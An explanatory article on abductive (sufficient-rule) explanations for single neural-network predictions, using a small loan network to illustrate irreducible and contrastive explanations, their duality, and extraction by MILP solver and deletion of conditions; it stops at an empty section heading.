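# Explaining one prediction of a neural network by a sufficient rule, and testing the rule on other samples

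## What does it mean to explain one prediction with a rule?

An abductive explanation is a rule that accounts for one output of a machine-learning model. The rule lists a few facts about the input that are enough to fix the class the model gives it, whatever the other facts might have been. For example, if a model approves a loan application, the rule might be "steady income and savings, therefore approve". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, date the first work of this kind to 2018 and 2019. It came out of automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to prove things, and was applied early on to neural networks. A person can read the reasons for a decision directly from a small decision tree, but not from the arithmetic of a neural network.

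### A classifier and a small loan network

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features, each with its own range of permitted values, and returns one class from a finite set. An explanation of its prediction concerns this function, even if the function is wrong about the world. For example, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) trained four neural networks separately on the same data, sixteen yes-or-no votes by members of the US House of Representatives. They then asked why each network classified the same voting record as Republican, and got four different rules, each using between three and five of the votes.

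A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer has one number for each class, and the class with the largest number is the prediction. With only two classes, the network can instead output a single number and compare it to a threshold. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant, so the trained network is a fixed set of equations.

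Here is one small enough to check by hand. Its four inputs x1, x2, x3 and x4 lie between 0 and 1 and stand for steady income, savings, a guarantor and property. It has two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

The prediction is "approve" when h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 and "refuse" otherwise.

The bias of −1 makes each unit behave like an "and". If x1 and x2 can only be 0 or 1, h1 is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. On 0/1 inputs the network therefore computes "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)". It approves 7 of the 16 possible inputs: four have both income and savings, four have both a guarantor and property, and the one with everything is in both groups. With fractional inputs, the units only approximate an "and". If x3 and x4 are 0, an applicant with 0.8 for income and 0.8 for savings has h1 = 0.6 and gets the loan. At 0.7 and 0.7, h1 is 0.4 and the output is "refuse".

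The instance is the one input whose prediction needs explaining. An example is (1, 1, 1, 0), an applicant with steady income, savings and a guarantor, but no property. For this applicant, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the sum is 1 and the prediction is "approve".

### Rules, and how they fare on other inputs

A rule consists of a conjunction of conditions on features, all true of the instance, and the class they supposedly imply. For this applicant, one rule is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, therefore approve". This rule is correct because the two conditions force h1 to equal 1 and h2 can never fall below 0, so the sum is at least 1 for every value of x3 and x4. Logicians say that the conditions and the network's equations together entail the class if every input that meets the conditions gets that class.

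The rule "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, therefore approve" fails, because a single counterexample is enough to show that its conditions do not entail approval. The instance meets both conditions and is approved, but the input (1, 0, 1, 0), which has only income and a guarantor, also meets them and gets "refuse".

Coverage and precision describe how a rule applies beyond the one input it explains. Coverage is the share of inputs in a stated population that meet the rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those inputs to which the model gives the rule's class. Over the 16 inputs made of 0s and 1s, each of the two rules above covers 4. The income-and-savings rule has a precision of 100%, and the income-and-guarantor rule has a precision of 75%.

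In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) built a method around these two quantities that estimates precision from samples instead of proving entailment. One of their test models, an ensemble of 400 decision trees, predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One rule they extracted was "FICO score of at most 649, therefore bad loan" (FICO is a US credit score). The rule for one good loan needed two conditions, a FICO score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

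### One prediction or the whole model

Those lending rules explain single predictions, and each covers only part of the input space. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the usual way to explain a whole model is to replace it with a simpler one, for example a neural network with a decision tree, on the assumption that the replacement is about as accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that this works in general. They argue that a simple model cannot fully capture a complex one, and that a user cannot know where the two differ.

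The formula "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" gives the loan network's output for every 0/1 input. Few networks have a complete explanation this short. The rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" covers only four of the seven approvals and doesn't determine the output for applicants without both income and savings. Nobody can write a complete one-line formula for a network with hundreds of inputs, but rules like this can still explain some of its predictions.

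Lists of feature weights also explain single predictions, and they are far more common than rules. The tool SHAP scores each feature by how much fixing it at the instance's value changes the model's average output, averaged over all the orders in which one could fix the features. If we count "approve" as 1, "refuse" as 0 and all sixteen 0/1 inputs as equally likely, the applicant's scores are about 0.32 for income, 0.32 for savings, 0.07 for the guarantor and −0.14 for the missing property. These scores rank the features sensibly, but they don't determine what the network does with an applicant who has only savings and a guarantor, so that applicant's result can't prove them wrong. A rule includes the conditions under which it applies, so every applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 is a test of it, and a single refusal among them would refute it.

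Ribeiro and colleagues say that weights have "unclear coverage", meaning that a user cannot tell which other inputs they apply to. In one of their examples, a model judges the sentiment of short reviews, and the word "not" gets a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A user who applies that weight to a sentence with "not good" will wrongly expect the model to judge it positive. The corresponding rule requires both "not" and "bad", so it does not apply to the second sentence.

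Weights and rules can also contradict each other. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two 0/1 features whose output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. At the input (1, 1), the first feature alone fixes the output, but its SHAP score is 0, while the second feature scores 0.25. They call such scores misleading, which assumes that the rule is the standard of relevance. Someone who wants average effects could reply that 0 is the correct average, because the effects of the values −1/2 and 3/2 cancel. Still, a person who reads 0 as "this feature did not matter" misunderstands the prediction.

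### Abduction in logic

The word "abductive" comes from a pattern of inference that Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, gloss as "deduction in reverse". Deduction starts from a theory and some facts and works out what follows. Abduction starts from a theory and an observation, and looks for facts that would make the observation follow. In their formal version, T is the theory and O the observation, and an explanation is a set of hypotheses H that meets two requirements:

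1. T ∪ H ⊨ O, meaning that the theory and the hypotheses together entail the observation.
2. T ∪ H is consistent.

H must be consistent because a contradiction entails everything. Without this requirement, "x1 = 1 and x1 = 0" would explain any loan decision. Many authors also require H to be minimal, so that it contains no unnecessary conditions.

Ignatiev and colleagues applied this scheme to neural networks. The theory T is the network, written as constraints. The observation O is the class, and the hypotheses H are statements that a feature has a certain value. In the loan example, T consists of the two ReLU equations and the threshold, O is "approve", and the explanation is H = {x1 = 1, x2 = 1}. H is always consistent with T because its values come from a real input. All the feature values of that input together are compatible with the equations, and leaving some out cannot create a conflict.

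The explanation also depends on which hypotheses the search may use. For features with two values, Ignatiev and colleagues first allowed either value of any feature. The search then finds conditions that lead to approval for any applicant, and {x3 = 1, x4 = 1} is as good an answer as {x1 = 1, x2 = 1}. But {x3 = 1, x4 = 1} can't explain this applicant's approval, because the applicant has no property. To explain a given input, they therefore allowed only the values that the input has. This restriction also makes the search possible for real-valued features, which have infinitely many possible values, because the input supplies exactly one value for each feature.

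### Peirce's abduction, and a dispute over the word

Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the term "abduction", meant something looser by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his form of the inference: we observe a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. For example, a man who finds his lawn wet in the morning might suppose that it rained, but he could be wrong, because a neighbour's sprinkler would also have wet the grass. Peirce saw abduction as a source of new hypotheses, which later testing would confirm or reject.

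Later writers shifted the emphasis from forming hypotheses to choosing among them, and often call this "inference to the best explanation". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) divides the process into four steps: observe something, generate hypotheses about it, judge how plausible they are, and select the best.

Hardly any of this applies to a neural network. Whether the applicant has savings is already recorded on the application form, so nobody has to guess. The theory is also complete, because every weight in the network is known. The only open question is which of the known facts are enough to guarantee the prediction, and a proof settles it with certainty, without any judgment of plausibility.

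A proof of that kind guarantees only that the rule is sufficient for the prediction, which may not amount to an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually no philosopher of science now regards entailment as sufficient for explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues met a practical form of this problem when they explained why a network had read a handwritten digit as a 3. Their rule fixed pixels mostly in the bottom part of the image, only because their program had tried to discard pixels from the top first. They called the result perfectly correct from a logical perspective, but conceded that it gave a user no reasonable hint of why the image got its class.

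Two groups of critics object to the field's use of the word, for nearly opposite reasons. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), who follow Peirce, complain in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference* that explanation tools return sets of attributions and leave people to work out which ones make a good explanation. They want systems that do this sifting themselves by performing "genuinely abductive inferences". They criticize feature weights and counterfactual examples, but a proved rule would hardly satisfy them either, since someone else must still choose among several correct explanations.

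The other complaint comes from logicians. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, write that the term abduction "is misused", because abduction proper "is not restricted to samples". In program verification, where abduction has a longer history, a hypothesis can be any formula that suffices. The loan network shows what the restriction excludes. The formula x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 entails approval, since it makes h1 at least 0.5. It applies to the applicant with 0.8 and 0.8, and it shows that more savings can make up for a less steady income. The rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" does neither. It excludes even an applicant with 0.99 for income, and it covers a region of zero volume in the continuous input space. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, from the same group, make the same criticism in their survey, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*,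 and describe the 2018 definition as restricted compared to the original notion.

They are right about the scope, but whether "misused" is fair depends on the definition of abduction. Kolárik and colleagues define the problem as a search for any suitable formula over the inputs. The definition that Ignatiev and colleagues took from propositional logic includes the set of permitted hypotheses in the problem statement, so restricting that set to the instance's own values still gives a legitimate, though small, abduction problem. Létoffé and colleagues, who defend the label, call this an "emergent controversy" and argue that their definition is connected to logical abduction.

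If a rule can be any formula, it may not help a reader understand the prediction. The condition h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 entails approval, and no formula could be more general, but it only restates how the network decides. Less extreme formulas are still hard to read. On a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, Labbaf and colleagues report that one of their more general kinds of formula contained 51 equations and inequalities on average, against about 8 for an ordinary abductive explanation.

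The narrow sense is nevertheless still used. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks, describes an abductive explanation as a subset of attributes forming a rule that guarantees the same prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) equates explanations with abductive explanations, and notes that other authors call them "prime implicant explanations" or "sufficient reasons". Peirce's sense is also still used, sometimes in related work. For example, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, is about generating and selecting hypotheses.

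## When is a rule sufficient for a prediction?

A rule is sufficient for a prediction if no input that meets its conditions gets a different class. Each condition fixes one feature at its value in the instance, so a list of the features is enough to reconstruct the rule, and the formal definition is about sets of features. Let v = (v1, …, vn) be the instance, κ the function that the model computes, and c = κ(v) the predicted class. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, give the condition for a set of features X in this form:

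for every input x: if xi = vi for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

"Every input" here means every combination of permitted values, whether or not any real applicant has it. Choosing a narrower set of inputs changes which rules count as sufficient.

The applicant (1, 1, 1, 0) has four features, so there are 16 possible sets of features, from the empty set to all four. Only the four sets that contain both x1 (income) and x2 (savings) are sufficient. If a set leaves out income, (0, 1, 1, 0) is a counterexample, and if it leaves out savings, (1, 0, 1, 0) is. Each differs from the applicant only in that feature and gets "refuse".

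### Irreducible and smallest explanations

The set of all features is sufficient for every instance of every model, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. The resulting rule only restates the application form and its outcome. To exclude unnecessary features, an abductive explanation must also be irreducible ("subset-minimal" in the literature), meaning that X is sufficient but no proper subset of X is.

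Huang and colleagues point out that we can check whether any smaller set of a rule's conditions is sufficient by removing each condition on its own. A rule with 20 conditions therefore needs only 20 checks, even though it has over a million subsets. Adding a condition to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because the extra condition can only reduce the number of inputs that could be counterexamples. So if any smaller subset were sufficient, at least one of the 20 sets with a single condition removed would contain it and would be sufficient too.

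An irreducible rule can still be long. If an applicant has 0.7 for all four features, each hidden unit is 0.4, the sum is 0.8, and the network approves. If any one feature falls to 0, its unit also falls to 0, and the sum drops to 0.4, which is below the threshold. The only abductive explanation therefore contains all four features.

Nor is an irreducible rule always the shortest. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a small classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and good grades. A student with all four gets in, and this decision has three abductive explanations:

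- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and good grades

The two longer explanations are irreducible, since no feature can be removed from either, but only the explanation with two features is a smallest one. Shih and colleagues refer to "the smallest subset of features" in their introduction, although their formal definition requires only irreducibility. Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish the two properties and consider irreducible explanations more relevant in practice, because finding a smallest one can take exponentially many calls to a solver.

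### From prime implicants to abductive explanations

The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) wanted a practical procedure for finding the shortest way to write a logical formula. This mattered to engineers because a shorter formula meant a simpler electric circuit. His formulas were lists of alternatives, like "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)". An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that makes the formula true, and a prime implicant is one that contains no shorter implicant. For the loan formula, "x1 and x2 and x3" is an implicant, but the only prime implicants are "x1 and x2" and "x3 and x4".

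Quine proved that a simplest formula of this kind consists entirely of prime implicants. He also showed that removing superfluous parts until none are left does not always produce a simplest formula. One of his examples has four alternatives, none of which can be dropped or shortened, but some equivalent formulas have only three.

Shih and colleagues used prime implicants to explain single decisions. They converted Bayesian network classifiers, which compare the probability of a class with a threshold, into decision diagrams that produce the same output for every input. They kept only the prime implicants that are true of the instance, which excludes "x3 and x4" for (1, 1, 1, 0). For a negative decision, they used the prime implicants of the formula's negation. In the loan network, one of these is "no savings and no property", which explains the refusal of (1, 0, 1, 0).

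They called the result a PI-explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues saw this as a first step towards explanations with guarantees, but objected that the diagrams can grow exponentially and that the method was specific to Bayesian networks. They replaced the diagram with constraints and used a version of prime implicants for first-order logic, in which conditions and equations can involve real numbers. This allowed them to explain the predictions of neural networks. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, then renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons".

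Both names mean the same thing as "abductive explanation", but some similar names mean something else. Huang and colleagues use "weak abductive explanation" for any sufficient set, even one with unnecessary elements. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) uses "general sufficient reason" for a less restrictive condition that can give more information about the decision.

### One prediction, several explanations

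A prediction can have more than one irreducible explanation. The applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) has two abductive explanations, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}. Neither contains the other, so the definition doesn't favor either one. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help, because both have two features.

A real classifier's prediction can have many explanations. Shih and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier on the same congressional votes that Ignatiev and colleagues used for their neural networks, and found 30 explanations for why it classified one member as a Republican. The two shortest each used 9 of the 16 votes.

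In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) listed every abductive explanation for every input in six datasets, using models made of many small decision trees. Inputs had an average of 1.8 explanations in the Lending Club loan data, 9.4 in the Adult census data and 59.2 in the German credit data. Some of these explanations may be redundant. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show that the number of redundant explanations can grow explosively if the definition of an explanation ignores dependencies between features.

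### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation shows why the network predicted this class, while a contrastive explanation shows why it did not predict another. A contrastive explanation is an irreducible set of features whose values could change in a way that changes the class, while all the other features stay as they are in the instance. For (1, 1, 1, 0) there are two, {x1} and {x2}, because losing either income or savings can make the network refuse the loan. The definition only requires that some change of value works. If income falls from 1 to 0.9, the network still approves, and it refuses only when income is below 0.5.

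For (1, 1, 1, 1), changing the prediction requires changing one feature from each half, so there are four contrastive explanations: {x1, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues proves that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the irreducible hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and the reverse. They obtained this from a theorem that Reiter published in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but a direct argument is short:

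1. Suppose X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then we can hold all of X fixed, change the features in Y and get another class, so X is not sufficient.
2. Suppose X is not sufficient. Then some change to the features outside X gives another class. Those features therefore include a contrastive explanation, and X shares no feature with it.

So a set of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the irreducible sufficient sets are the irreducible hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. By the same reasoning, the irreducible contrastive explanations are the irreducible hitting sets of the sufficient sets. The table also includes an applicant with none of the four attributes, whose explanations are those of (1, 1, 1, 1) with the two columns swapped.

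| Applicant | Class | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | approve | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | approve | {x1, x2}, {x3, x4} | {x1, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x2, x3}, {x2, x4} |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | refuse | {x1, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x2, x3}, {x2, x4} | {x1, x2}, {x3, x4} |

In an example from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a university rejects an applicant, and either of two sets of facts is sufficient for the rejection: a failed interview and a failed essay, or a failed interview, a low test score and medium grades. Three minimal sets share at least one fact with each of these: the interview alone, the essay with the test score, and the essay with the grades. The paper calls them "necessary reasons". They are more useful to the applicant than the sufficient sets because they show which results could have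 changed the decision if they had been different.

In the experiments on six datasets, contrastive explanations were more numerous than abductive explanations but smaller, and many had just one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them because they are smaller. The duality also helps with computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding contrastive explanations first and then a smallest hitting set is often more efficient than searching for a smallest explanation directly. If a model has more than two classes, the duality holds for "why not any other class?" but not for "why not this particular class?".

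### Sufficiency and causes

One objection to treating a sufficient rule as an explanation is that the features in the rule may not have caused the prediction. The rule "income and savings, therefore approve" is sufficient for (1, 1, 1, 1), but this applicant would have got the loan without savings. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, and it is awkward to say that the savings caused it.

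Darwiche and Hirth deal with this by saying that a classifier makes a decision "because" of certain facts only if those facts are the sole sufficient reason for it. The loan network approves (1, 1, 1, 0) because of income and savings. No such statement is true of (1, 1, 1, 1). They also define statements of the form "even if … because …". The network would approve (1, 1, 1, 1) even if the applicant had no savings, because of the guarantor and the property.

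Another version of the objection is that people usually want to know why a model made one prediction and not another, rather than what was enough for the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that abductive explanations lack this "pragmatic component". The duality between abductive and contrastive explanations is a good reply, since anyone who has all the abductive explanations can work out the contrastive ones.

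Both kinds of explanation describe only what happens to the network's output when someone edits the input. Reasoning about the network's equations cannot tell us whether savings make people more likely to repay, or whether an applicant could find a guarantor without giving up something else on the form.

### Choosing among explanations

The second objection is that a user usually sees only one of many explanations, and the choice can be arbitrary or self-serving. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that admits students with good grades who also meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, they are male, or they come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Two explanations are correct, "good grades and exam" and "good grades and rich hometown". If the university shows her only the first, she can't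 tell that her hometown could have got her in.

Lisa's admission is not biased by their definition, because changing only her sex and hometown would not affect it. But they prove that a classifier makes a biased decision for somebody exactly when a sufficient reason for one of its decisions includes a protected feature. Lisa's first explanation is not evidence of bias, but her second includes a protected feature and therefore proves that the classifier makes a biased decision for somebody else.

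The obvious remedy is to list all the explanations. For the tree models on the six datasets, this took an average of about 17 seconds per applicant in the German credit dataset and under 3 seconds per input in the other five. For linear classifiers, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm in which the delay between explanations grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives evidence that listing all sufficient reasons is hard even for decision trees, which are usually considered the easy case.

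An explainer also needs the list of sufficient reasons to be complete, whereas someone simplifying a circuit, which was Quine's purpose, can discard a prime implicant that the others make redundant. Darwiche and Hirth warn that the algorithm of Shih and colleagues, which descends from such simplification methods, can miss sufficient reasons because it discards redundant ones. They instead join all the reasons with "or" into a single formula, the "complete reason". For (1, 1, 1, 0) this is "x1 and x2", and for (1, 1, 1, 1) it is "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)". They can compute it in linear time however many reasons there are, provided that the classifier has already been converted into a suitable logical circuit, which can be the slow part.

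A loan applicant doesn't want to read a complete list of 59 rules, so someone has to choose among them. A third objection is that the shortest rule may rely on features that people consider irrelevant, because counting conditions treats all features alike. One solution is to give each feature a penalty and pick the explanation with the lowest total. In the admissions example, suppose that work experience has a penalty of 3 and every other feature has a penalty of 1. The shortest explanation, "work experience and good grades", then totals 4, so "first application, exam and good grades" wins with a total of 3.

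The abduction problem that Ignatiev and colleagues started from in 2018 already included such costs, but they set them all to 1. Later work on trees focuses more on preferences, including *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2022). *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees* (Bounia, Goliot and Chafik) lets users define the criteria themselves. It matters a great deal who sets the costs, because preferences can make the problem of selective explanation worse. For example, a university that put a high cost on "rich hometown" would always show Lisa the harmless explanation.

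Sometimes a feature that looks irrelevant reveals what the model has learned. In another experiment from the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one genuine 6, many pixels were contrastive explanations on their own, including some at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the model had learned to detect them. By the duality, a pixel that can change the class on its own belongs to every abductive explanation, so no system of preferences could have removed it.

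### Features common to all explanations

Instead of choosing one explanation, we can report the features that all the explanations share. Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. For (1, 1, 1, 0), income and savings are necessary, and the guarantor and property are irrelevant. A feature is necessary exactly when the class can still change with all the other features fixed, so one sufficiency check is enough to test it.

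The set of necessary features can be empty. For (1, 1, 1, 1), all four features are relevant but none is necessary, and the same happens whenever a model takes a majority vote and the vote isn't close. Necessity is also defined by changing one feature at a time. Darwiche and Hirth give a classifier that outputs 1 if Z is true and X and Y are equal. When all three are true, each is necessary, yet changing X and Y together leaves the output at 1.

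Relevance is harder to establish. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for monotone classifiers, in which raising a feature can never lower the class and checking a single rule is easy. The loan network is monotone. An auditor looking for bias like that in Lisa's case needs to know whether a protected feature is relevant, because its presence in just one explanation out of 59 is enough to prove bias.

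## How is a sufficient rule extracted from a neural network?

The loan network has only 16 possible 0/1 inputs, so a person can check a rule against all of them. With 30 yes-or-no features there would be over a billion inputs, and with real-valued features there are infinitely many. At the AAAI conference in 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues presented a method that proves sufficiency without trying inputs one by one. They write the network as constraints, add the requirement that the class differ from the predicted one, and give everything to a solver, a program that either finds values that meet all the constraints or proves that there are none. The method works for any model that can be written as constraints that a solver can handle.

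### Writing the network as constraints

Most of a neural network is linear. Each weighted sum is a linear equation, and the range of each feature is a pair of linear inequalities, such as 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. The exception is the ReLU function, which has a bend at 0. Mixed integer linear programming (MILP) can represent the bend because it combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. A MILP solver usually minimizes an objective function. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) points out that if there is no objective function, the solver only has to determine whether a solution exists.

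Ignatiev and colleagues took their encoding from Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, who used it to find small changes to an image that make a network misread a digit. The encoding adds two variables to each unit. One of them, s, holds the size of the weighted sum when the sum is negative. The other, z, is an on/off variable that can only be 0 or 1. For the first hidden unit of the loan network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the constraints are:

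- x1 + x2 − 1 = h1 − s1
- h1 ≥ 0 and s1 ≥ 0
- z1 is 0 or 1
- if z1 = 1, then h1 ≤ 0
- if z1 = 0, then s1 ≤ 0

If z1 = 1, h1 must be at least 0 and at most 0, so it is 0 and the unit is off. Then x1 + x2 − 1 = −s1, which is possible only when x1 + x2 − 1 is negative or zero. If z1 = 0, then s1 = 0 and h1 = x1 + x2 − 1, which is possible only when x1 + x2 − 1 is positive or zero. The second unit has the same constraints with x3, x4, h2, s2 and z2.

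Without the on/off variable, the constraints would allow outputs that the network never produces. For an applicant with neither income nor savings, x1 + x2 − 1 is −1. The correct solution is h1 = 0 and s1 = 1, but h1 = 0.5 and s1 = 1.5 also satisfy the equation, and with those values the applicant would be approved. Fischetti and Jo note that one can always add the same amount to both variables, and call preventing this the only critical issue in modelling a ReLU.

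Once all the inputs are fixed, the constraints allow exactly one value for each unit's output, which is the value the network computes. Every permitted input therefore gives a solution. If a solver later finds no solution, the cause must be the conditions added to the network's constraints.

Carvalho and colleagues compared this encoding with an alternative without s. For the first unit, the alternative requires h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, and adds two upper limits, h1 ≤ z1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − z1, where z1 = 1 means that the unit is on. The upper limits are correct only because x1 + x2 − 1 always lies between −1 and 1. In a larger network, a program has to compute such bounds for every unit in advance. Bounds that are too narrow would exclude real inputs and could make an insufficient rule look proved, while very wide bounds slow the solver down. On 12 small datasets, the alternative encoding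 took up to 18% less time to build, but computing the explanations took about as long with either encoding.

Tight bounds also help with the original encoding. Fischetti and Jo ran their search for misread digits on a network with five hidden layers of 10 or 20 units. The solver finished 7% of the searches within five minutes with its own bounds, and 67% with tighter bounds that they had computed for each unit.

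### Searching for a counterexample

To test the rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, therefore approve", we add x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and the negated prediction h1 + h2 < 0.5 to the network's constraints. The other two features can take any value between 0 and 1. If the solver finds a solution, it has found an applicant with income and savings whom the network refuses, so the rule is not sufficient. If it proves that there is no solution, the rule is sufficient.

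There is no solution here, because income and savings alone make h1 + h2 at least 1. A MILP solver proves this by splitting the problem into cases. Once every on/off variable z is fixed, only linear constraints over real numbers remain, and these are quick to solve. The loan network has two such variables and therefore at most four cases, while a network with 20 hidden units can have over a million. The solver can usually rule out many cases at once, but their number is the main reason large networks are hard to explain with this method.

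For the rule "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, therefore approve", the solver will find a solution, which might be (1, 0, 1, 0) or (1, 0.2, 1, 0.1). The output is "refuse" for both. For the second, h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.1.

A network with several classes outputs a score for each, and the negated prediction is that at least one other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. Linear constraints can't directly express this "or" condition, so Carvalho and colleagues add a 0/1 variable for each other class j. If the variable is 1, class j must score at least as high as the predicted class, and at least one of the variables must be 1. Many networks convert their final scores into probabilities, but the encoding can omit this step because it doesn't change which score is highest.

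The limited precision of computer arithmetic slightly weakens the guarantee. A MILP solver does not accept a strict inequality such as h1 + h2 < 0.5, so the constraint has to include a small margin, for example h1 + h2 ≤ 0.4999. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* used a margin of 0.0001 and ran every counterexample through the trained network to confirm that the class changed. This check catches false counterexamples but not missed ones, such as an applicant with a sum of 0.49995, whom the network refuses but the constraints exclude. Inputs this close to the boundary are not rare in such searches, since in 35.1% of the cases the changed input that the solver found for a neural network had a margin of about 0.0001, the smallest allowed. Carvalho and colleagues avoid the problem by counting ties between classes as counterexamples, which at worst makes a rule longer than necessary.

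### Deleting conditions one at a time

The solver can now test any rule, but it doesn't propose one. Ignatiev and colleagues start with the rule that fixes every feature, which is always sufficient, and try to shorten it:

1. Take the next feature and remove its condition.
2. Run the solver on the conditions that remain.
3. If there is no counterexample, leave the condition out permanently. If there is one, put the condition back.
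4. After the last feature, return the conditions that are left.

For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), the algorithm runs as follows.

| Feature tested | Remaining conditions | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | keep x1 |
| x2 | x1 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | keep x2 |
| x3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x4 = 0 | none | drop x3 |
| x4 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | none | drop x4 |

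The result is {x1, x2}, this applicant's only abductive explanation. The algorithm needs only one solver call per feature and never has to recheck a feature it has kept. It kept x1 because a counterexample met all the other conditions. Later steps only remove conditions, so that counterexample still meets the others that remain, and x1 is still needed at the end.

The procedure is much older than its use on neural networks. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions that some authors see it in 19th-century work. The survey also shows that the procedure can find contrastive explanations with a small change. The changed algorithm starts with all features free and goes through them one at a time. It fixes a feature at its value in the instance if some change to the remaining free features can still alter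 the class. For (1, 1, 1, 1), it fixes x1 and x3 and returns the features left free, {x2, x4}.

The algorithm can also start from any other sufficient rule. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest using the algorithm to check and shorten explanations from methods without guarantees. If such a method returned "income, savings and a guarantor, therefore approve", one solver call would confirm that the rule is sufficient, and three more would remove the guarantor and keep the other two conditions. If the method returned "income and a guarantor", the first call would produce a counterexample.

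### Different orders, different rules

When a prediction has several abductive explanations, the order in which the algorithm tests the features determines which one it returns. For example, the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) has all four features. In the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the algorithm drops income (x1) and then savings (x2), because the guarantor and property are enough for approval. It keeps the guarantor (x3), because (0, 0, 0, 1) is refused, and property (x4), because (0, 0, 1, 0) is refused. The result is {x3, x4}. In the reverse order, it drops property and the guarantor first and returns {x1, x2}.

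The order in which the algorithm tests the conditions can also change the length of the rule. The student in the admissions example of Shih and colleagues had three explanations, and the shortest was "work experience and good grades". If the algorithm tests work experience first, it drops that condition, because first application, exam and good grades are enough without it. It then has to keep all three. If it tests first application and exam before the others, it drops both and returns the shortest rule.

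The algorithm can produce any abductive explanation if it first tests all the features outside that explanation. Trying every order of the features would therefore find a smallest explanation, but even 14 features have about 87 billion orders.

### Finding a smallest explanation

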